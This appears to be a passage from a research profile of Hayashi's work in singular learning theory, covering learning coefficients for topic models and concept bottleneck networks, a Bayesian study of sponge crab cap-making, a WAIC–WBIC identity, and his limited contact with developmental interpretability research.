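Hayashi tested the theorem with M = 10, N = 5 and two true topics, fitting models with two to five topics. For each model, he generated 100 datasets of 1,000 words and ran a Gibbs sampler with uniform priors. He discarded the first 10,000 steps, kept 2,000 draws from the rest, and measured the generalization error on 200,000 new words. As in the NMF experiment, he combined this error with the error estimated by WAIC.

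| Topics H | Half the number of parameters | Theoretical λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 10.79 ± 0.86 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 12 | 12.25 ± 0.95 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 13.5 | 13.57 ± 1.04 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 15 | 14.80 ± 1.14 |

Hayashi concludes that the results are consistent with the theorem because every theoretical value is within one standard deviation of the estimate. This test is lenient because the standard deviations describe the spread between individual datasets, and an average over 100 datasets is about ten times more precise. The estimates for two and three topics are roughly three standard errors above the theoretical values.

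The discrepancies are only 2–3%, though, and Hayashi says that 1,000 words is too few for the asymptotic formula to be exact. For the larger models, the experiment clearly rules out half the parameter count as the learning coefficient. With five topics, half the parameter count is 32.5, and the estimate is less than half of that.

### A growing collection of documents

The theorem fixes the number of documents and lets n grow, so the documents have to get longer. In practice, more text usually means more documents. Each new document adds H − 1 parameters, so the model grows with the data.

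Hayashi told his examiners that he could not yet treat this kind of growth, because the model and the prior are fixed in singular learning theory. Letting H go to infinity in the formula for λ gives the limit (MN − N)/2, but this limit can be taken only after n has gone to infinity.

The restriction matters for collections of realistic size. Suppose there are 1,000 documents, a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a true rank of 20 and a model with 50 topics. Then λ is 124,000, while half the number of parameters is about 274,000. An expected error of 0.01 requires 12.4 million words, or 12,400 per document. If the documents are 300-word news items, the collection has 300,000 words. This is fewer than the number of parameters, so λ/n is probably a poor guide to the error.

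*Dirichlet moment tensors and the correspondence between admixture and mixture* (2025) instead treats each document's topic shares as a random draw and averages over them. Each observation is then a whole document, and adding documents does not add parameters. The paper proves how fast the posterior concentrates around the truth, but such a rate does not give the constant λ needed to plan a sample size.

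### Is sampling worth the computing time?

Watanabe proved that point estimates in singular models, whether they maximize the likelihood or the posterior, have an error coefficient above d/2. In the worked example with 1,000 words, the expected error of a point estimate is therefore at least 0.0185, compared with about 0.012 for Bayesian prediction.

An examiner asked how much computation this improvement requires. Hayashi answered that point estimates are not that fast to compute in singular models, because the optimization is unstable and rarely reaches the global optimum. He added that even if they do save time, the loss of accuracy is too large to justify using them.

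He gave no timings, and the second part of his answer depends on the amount of data. The guaranteed advantage in the example is 6.5/n, which is 0.0065 at 1,000 words and 0.000065 at 100,000. Someone with a lot of text and few topics might reasonably prefer the faster method.

Variational inference is another fast option. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that the variational free energy and generalization loss differ from the exact Bayesian values even asymptotically. Shinichi Nakajima and colleagues worked out the variational free energy of LDA in 2014, so an examiner asked why Hayashi had not used it to bound the approximation error, as he had for NMF. Hayashi said he could not yet make the comparison because he did not know how the Dirichlet prior affects the exact λ.

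### Dirichlet priors

LDA is named after the Dirichlet prior, which analysts usually put on both the topics and the document shares. The prior's density is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power α − 1. The density is uniform when α = 1. As any share approaches zero, the density goes to infinity if α is below 1, which favours documents with few topics, and falls to zero if α is above 1.

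Hayashi's theorem requires a prior that is positive and bounded. The uniform Dirichlet prior and a normal distribution restricted to the allowed region both qualify, but the other Dirichlet priors do not. He calls the case of these other priors one of the most important problems left for LDA.

For α above 1, the theorem's value should still hold if H0 = r. The prior is positive at the solution with a copied topic, so λ cannot be higher than that value. It is also bounded everywhere, so λ cannot be lower.

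A small α lowers λ. In the worked example, the third topic is unnecessary, so the model can also fit the truth by giving it almost no share of any document. The prior probability that all five shares are below a small number ε is roughly proportional to ε^(5α). The error is quadratic in the shares, so this adds half the exponent, 2.5α, to the two-topic value of 10.5. Therefore λ is at most 10.5 + 2.5α, which is below 12 when α is less than 0.6. At α = 0.1, λ is at most 10.75.

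Takumi Watanabe, a member of Sumio Watanabe's group, worked with him on a simpler model in which each document has only one topic. Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, solved the case of two topics when the truth has one. With a vocabulary of L words, all with positive true probability, and a Dirichlet prior on the topic proportions,

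λ = (L − 1)/2 + min(α/2, (L − 1)/4)

For five words, λ is 2.25 at α = 0.5, rises to 3 at α = 2, and then stays constant. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) describes such phase transitions as a general feature of mixture models with Dirichlet priors.

The exact learning coefficient of LDA still seems to be unknown when the prior has α below 1. In that case, an analyst can use Hayashi's value as an upper bound when H0 = r, because the prior is positive at the solution with a copied topic.

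## What applied and interpretability research has he done from industry?

Hayashi worked as a data scientist at NTT DATA Mathematical Systems while he was proving theorems about matrix factorization and topic models, and his most detailed published data analysis is about crabs.

### Do sponge crabs have individual habits?

Sponge crabs cut off a piece of sponge, hollow it out and carry it on their backs as camouflage. In *Individual behavioral type captured by a Bayesian model comparison of cap making*, Harada, Hayashi and Kagaya (2020) asked whether individual crabs do this in their own consistent ways, or whether body size and chance explain the differences between them.

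The team caught 40 crabs of the species *Lauridromia dehaani* at a fishing port in Wakayama, filmed two and tested the other 38. In each trial, a crab could choose between three pieces of melamine foam, a white foam used for household cleaning. The small piece was smaller than any of the crabs, and the large piece was bigger than all of them. The researchers checked once a day and ended the trial after five days if the crab wasn't carrying anything. They recorded which size it chose, how much it trimmed off, how large a hollow it made and how many days it took. Eight crabs did three or five trials each and the other 30 did one, for a total of 68 trials.

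Harada and colleagues fitted 26 models, six for each behaviour except trimming, which had eight. Some were hierarchical, meaning each crab had its own baseline drawn from a shared distribution, and the rest used one baseline for all crabs. The models also differed in whether they used shell width, missing legs, sex or the size of sponge chosen.

Hierarchical models are singular, so the usual Akaike information criterion does not apply, and the team compared the models by WAIC. For a hierarchical model, the version of WAIC to use depends on whether the aim is to predict another trial with the same crab or a trial with a new one. Harada and colleagues chose to predict a trial with a new crab and averaged over the distribution of baselines. A model without individual baselines also predicts a new crab, so this choice let them compare both kinds of model on the same task.

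These are the best scores per trial (lower is better):

| Behaviour | With individual baselines | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sponge | −2.13 | 0.85 |
| Area trimmed | −2.08 | 7.40 |
| Size of hollow | 4.45 | 4.54 |
| Days taken | 1.10 | 1.28 |

The hierarchical model performs better each time, and Harada and colleagues conclude that the crabs have individual behavioural types, though the effect on the size of the hollow is weaker.

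However, the two negative scores are impossible under the paper's definition of WAIC. A crab's choice has three possible outcomes, and the team rounded the trimmed area to a whole number, so each outcome has a probability of at most 1. The negative logarithm of such a probability is never below zero, and WAIC only adds a variance to it. The computation probably went wrong, perhaps in the numerical integration over baselines, which all the hierarchical scores depend on. Until someone recomputes the scores from the team's published data and code, the evidence for individual types is weak, especially as only eight crabs had more than one trial.

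The simpler findings do not depend on WAIC. No crab chose the small sponge, and seven made no cap. Crabs wider than about 9 cm never took a sponge. Larger crabs tended to choose the large piece, trim less off it and make bigger hollows. The time they took had no obvious relation to their size.

Hayashi's dissertation also lists a paper he wrote with Akira Ito and others for the 2020 World Conference on Earthquake Engineering about using machine learning to predict damage to telecommunication conduits. He, Akira Saigo and Kotaro Ito presented a method for finding lesions in CT scans at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2019 conference. The method combined the object detector YOLOv3 with domain knowledge.

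### Concept bottleneck models

At Aisin, Hayashi and Yoshihide Sawada extended the study of how interpretability affects prediction error to neural networks. They studied the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts human-labelled concepts and then predicts its output from those concepts alone. For example, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained one in 2020 to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, with clinical findings as the concepts. The last step is linear, so a doctor can read the weight on each finding much like a coefficient in a regression. But someone has to label every concept in the training data.

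A multitask network uses the same labels but predicts the concepts and the output side by side from one hidden layer. A user can therefore see which concepts occur with which outputs, but the output does not have to pass through the concepts.

Hayashi and Sawada analysed the simplest version, a linear network with three layers. It has N inputs x, K concepts c and M outputs y, with

c = Bx + noise

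y = ABx + noise

Training minimizes ‖y − ABx‖² + γ‖c − Bx‖², where γ > 0 sets the weight given to the concepts. Without the second term, this is unrestricted matrix factorization, which is singular.

In 2023, Hayashi and Sawada proved that the concept labels make the model regular. A parameter is correct only if AB = A0B0 and B = B0. The labels determine B, and once B is known, the outputs determine A. With a single correct parameter, the learning coefficient is half the number of weights:

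λ = K(M + N)/2

The value of γ makes no difference. If the output is a category, such as a bird species, M − 1 replaces M because the probabilities sum to one.

The last step of the proof requires that no true concept be a linear combination of the others, but the theorem does not state this assumption. If two concepts always agree, like the commercials and mailings that always go out together, the network can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions, so the model is singular. The rest of the argument still works and gives λ = {M × rank(B0) + KN}/2, which is smaller than K(M + N)/2. The larger value is always too high if there are more concepts than inputs.

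In a network with six inputs, four concepts and two outputs (N = 6, K = 4, M = 2), λ = 4 × 8/2 = 16 if the concepts are not redundant. An ordinary linear network that predicts only the two outputs has a λ of at most 6. The error in the theorem covers the concepts as well as the outputs, and the 24 weights that predict the concepts account for 12 of the 16. The larger λ therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck makes predictions of the outputs worse, although Hayashi and Sawada's 2024 paper cites the theorem as showing that it reduces generalization performance. If the model is correct, the extra concept labels can only improve a Bayesian's predictions of the outputs, on average over the prior.

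### Bottleneck or multitask?

The multitask network predicts the same quantities, so it makes a fairer comparison. It is an ordinary linear network with M + K outputs, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives its λ directly.

In the example, a multitask network with four hidden units also has a λ of 16, and the two models then express the same set of predictions in different ways. Adding hidden units to the multitask network raises its λ to 17 with five units and to 18 with seven, where it levels off. This increase cannot happen in the bottleneck model, because its hidden units are the concepts.

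Redundant concepts favour the multitask network. If the four concepts depend on only two combinations of the inputs, a multitask network with two hidden units has λ = 10, while the bottleneck model has λ = 14 by the corrected formula. Hayashi and Sawada use K(M + N)/2 for the bottleneck model throughout, which would give 16.

They also give a general rule for which model has the lower λ, but in the 2023 version one case of the rule does not follow from their formulas. With four hidden units and a true rank of 2, the formulas give a λ of 16 for the bottleneck model and 13.5 for the multitask model. Under the rule, multitask has the lower λ only with five or more concepts, so the rule wrongly favors the bottleneck here. It is safer to calculate the two values directly.

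All of this assumes that the concepts contain everything the output depends on. If the arthritis grade also depends on something in the X-ray that no finding describes, the bottleneck model will still make some error no matter how much data it is trained on, and comparing learning coefficients does not reveal that error.

### Leaving some concepts unlabelled

In a partial concept bottleneck model, people label only some of the concepts, and the network learns the remaining hidden units. Sawada and Nakamura proposed a model of this kind in 2022, as did Li and colleagues. This requires less labelling, and in their experiments it predicted better than the fully labelled model.

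In 2024, Hayashi and Sawada proved an upper bound for the linear case. With K1 unlabelled and K2 labelled concepts,

λ ≤ λ_MF(M, N, K1, r) + K2(M + N)/2

where λ_MF is Aoyagi and Watanabe's coefficient and r is the true rank of the unlabelled part. The proof separates the errors of the labelled and unlabelled parts with the same inequality as Hayashi's work on non-negative matrix factorization. Since λ_MF is at most K1(M + N)/2, the bound never exceeds K(M + N)/2, the value with every concept labelled.

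Suppose that two of the four concepts in the example are unlabelled and that the unlabelled part has rank 1. Then M + K1 = 4 is less than N + r = 7, so

λ_MF = {K1 M + r(N − K1)}/2 = (4 + 4)/2 = 4

The labelled part adds 2 × 8/2 = 8. So λ is at most 12, compared with 16 for the fully labelled model.

The true value is often even lower, because the two parts can compensate for each other's errors. If the labelled concepts are not redundant, changing their output weights can cancel any error in two of the six input directions, so the unlabelled part has to fit only the other four. If it still has rank 1 in those four directions, λ is exactly 8 + 3 = 11.

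Hayashi and Sawada conclude that the partial model outperforms the full one, but they note that the two models observe different numbers of concepts. The full model has to predict four concepts and two outputs, while the partial model has to predict only two concepts and two outputs. The partial model's lower λ is therefore unsurprising and does not show that its outputs are more accurate. The earlier experiments are better evidence on output accuracy. Their results may have a different explanation, such as unlabelled units picking up information that the named concepts miss.

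Leaving concepts unlabelled also makes the model harder to interpret. Mixing the unlabelled units together and adjusting their output weights to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine what any one of these units represents.

### What the linear assumption leaves out

A linear network can represent only linear functions of its inputs, however many layers it has. The deep networks people use on X-rays or bird photographs are non-linear, so neither theorem applies to them as a whole.

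Hayashi and Sawada defend their use of a linear model by pointing to transfer learning. An engineer can freeze a pretrained deep network and feed its internal features into a small linear concept bottleneck model. Training then changes only the linear model, and the theorems describe its error, with N as the number of features.

This is a reasonable use for the result, but it requires the concepts to be roughly linear in the frozen features. N may also be large. With 512 features, 100 concepts and 10 outputs, λ is 26,100, so the leading term λ/n probably means little without tens of thousands of labelled examples. Hayashi and Sawada say the approach would need numerical tests, and neither paper contains any experiments.

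The training method matters too. The theorems cover joint training, where the network learns A and B together. If A and B are trained separately, with A learning from the true concept labels, the model is also regular. A third method trains B first, then A on the concepts that B predicts. Hayashi and Sawada could not analyse a Bayesian version of this because its prior depends on the data, which singular learning theory does not allow for. The theory also assumes Bayesian averaging, whereas engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent. Hayashi and Sawada list this difference as an open problem.

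### Linking WAIC and WBIC

After moving to Toyota Central R&D Labs, Hayashi worked with Takuro Kutsuna, also of Toyota, and Sawa Takamuku of Aisin on WAIC and WBIC, Watanabe's estimates of the generalization loss and the free energy, respectively. Computing both normally requires sampling twice.

WAIC uses the ordinary posterior. It adds V/n to the average loss on the n observations, where V is the sum of the posterior variances of each observation's log likelihood. WBIC averages the total loss, which is the negative log likelihood of all the data, over a flatter posterior that raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n (about 0.145 for 1,000 observations). Samples drawn from the ordinary posterior for WAIC therefore don't follow the posterior that WBIC needs.

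In 2025, Hayashi and colleagues proved that

n E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν + o(1)

Here ν, the singular fluctuation at the flatter posterior, is V/(2 log n) averaged over datasets. They solved the expansion of WBIC for the loss of the best parameter, which both criteria contain, and substituted the result into the expansion of WAIC.

For a regular model with two parameters that contains the true distribution, λ and ν are both 1. With 1,000 observations, WBIC then exceeds n times WAIC by about 5.9 − 1 = 4.9 on average.

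The theorem requires independent observations and a bounded parameter region. The log likelihood must vary analytically with the parameters, and the prior must be smooth apart from possible zeros of a regular kind. Near the best parameters, the mean square of the log likelihood ratio must be at most a constant times its mean. These are the usual conditions for WAIC and WBIC, and they do not require the model to contain the true distribution.

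Hayashi and colleagues replace the unknown λ in the equation with Imai's estimate, which comes from the same flatter posterior. The whole right-hand side can then be computed from one set of samples, which could halve the sampling needed to compute both criteria.

It does not yet save any computation in practice. The error in Imai's estimate shrinks like 1/√(log n), but the equation multiplies it by log n, so the error in n times WAIC can grow like √(log n). When two models both contain the true distribution, the expected difference in n times WAIC is just the difference in their λ, which stays constant as n grows. The approximation is too rough to choose between such models reliably, although it may be good enough to reject a model that fits badly. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the ordinary posterior gives a more accurate WAIC, and leave experiments to future work.

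They also suggest testing a neural network for overfitting by estimating the training loss of the best parameter and checking whether the trained network's loss is lower. Some gap is normal, because training to the minimum always gives a loss at or below that of the best parameter. The test would therefore need a threshold for how large a gap indicates overfitting.

### Contact with AI alignment

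Some AI safety researchers use singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on this approach, invited Hayashi to speak at the Developmental Interpretability Conference in November 2023.

Hayashi spoke about his own results on non-negative matrix factorization, topic models and concept bottleneck models, and argued that a restriction can change which singularity determines the error. He also presented the bound for partially labelled concepts months before the paper came out. He proposed finding the learning coefficients of other concept-based methods as future work. He did not discuss AI risk in his slides.

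Hayashi also organised a one-day workshop on singular learning theory with Akifumi Okuno of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics and Satoru Tokuda of Kyushu University. The proposal, which Kyushu University published, is mainly about bringing together researchers who have become scattered across machine learning, statistics and physics. It also mentions growing interest in applications such as AI alignment as one reason to expect closer ties with industry.

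Kyushu University scheduled the workshop for 20 November 2026, in person and on Zoom. The programme had Hayashi giving a tutorial, followed by four talks:

- Yoshiyuki Ninomiya of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics on an information criterion
- Shintaro Fukushima of Toyota Motor Corporation, with no title announced
- Hiroshi Yano of Toyota Central R&D Labs on quantum singular models
- Yuki Kurumadani of Osaka University on upper bounds for the learning coefficients of three-layer neural networks

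The programme dates from before the event, and there is no public confirmation that the workshop took place or that all five spoke. Hayashi has made no known public statement on AI risk or governance.
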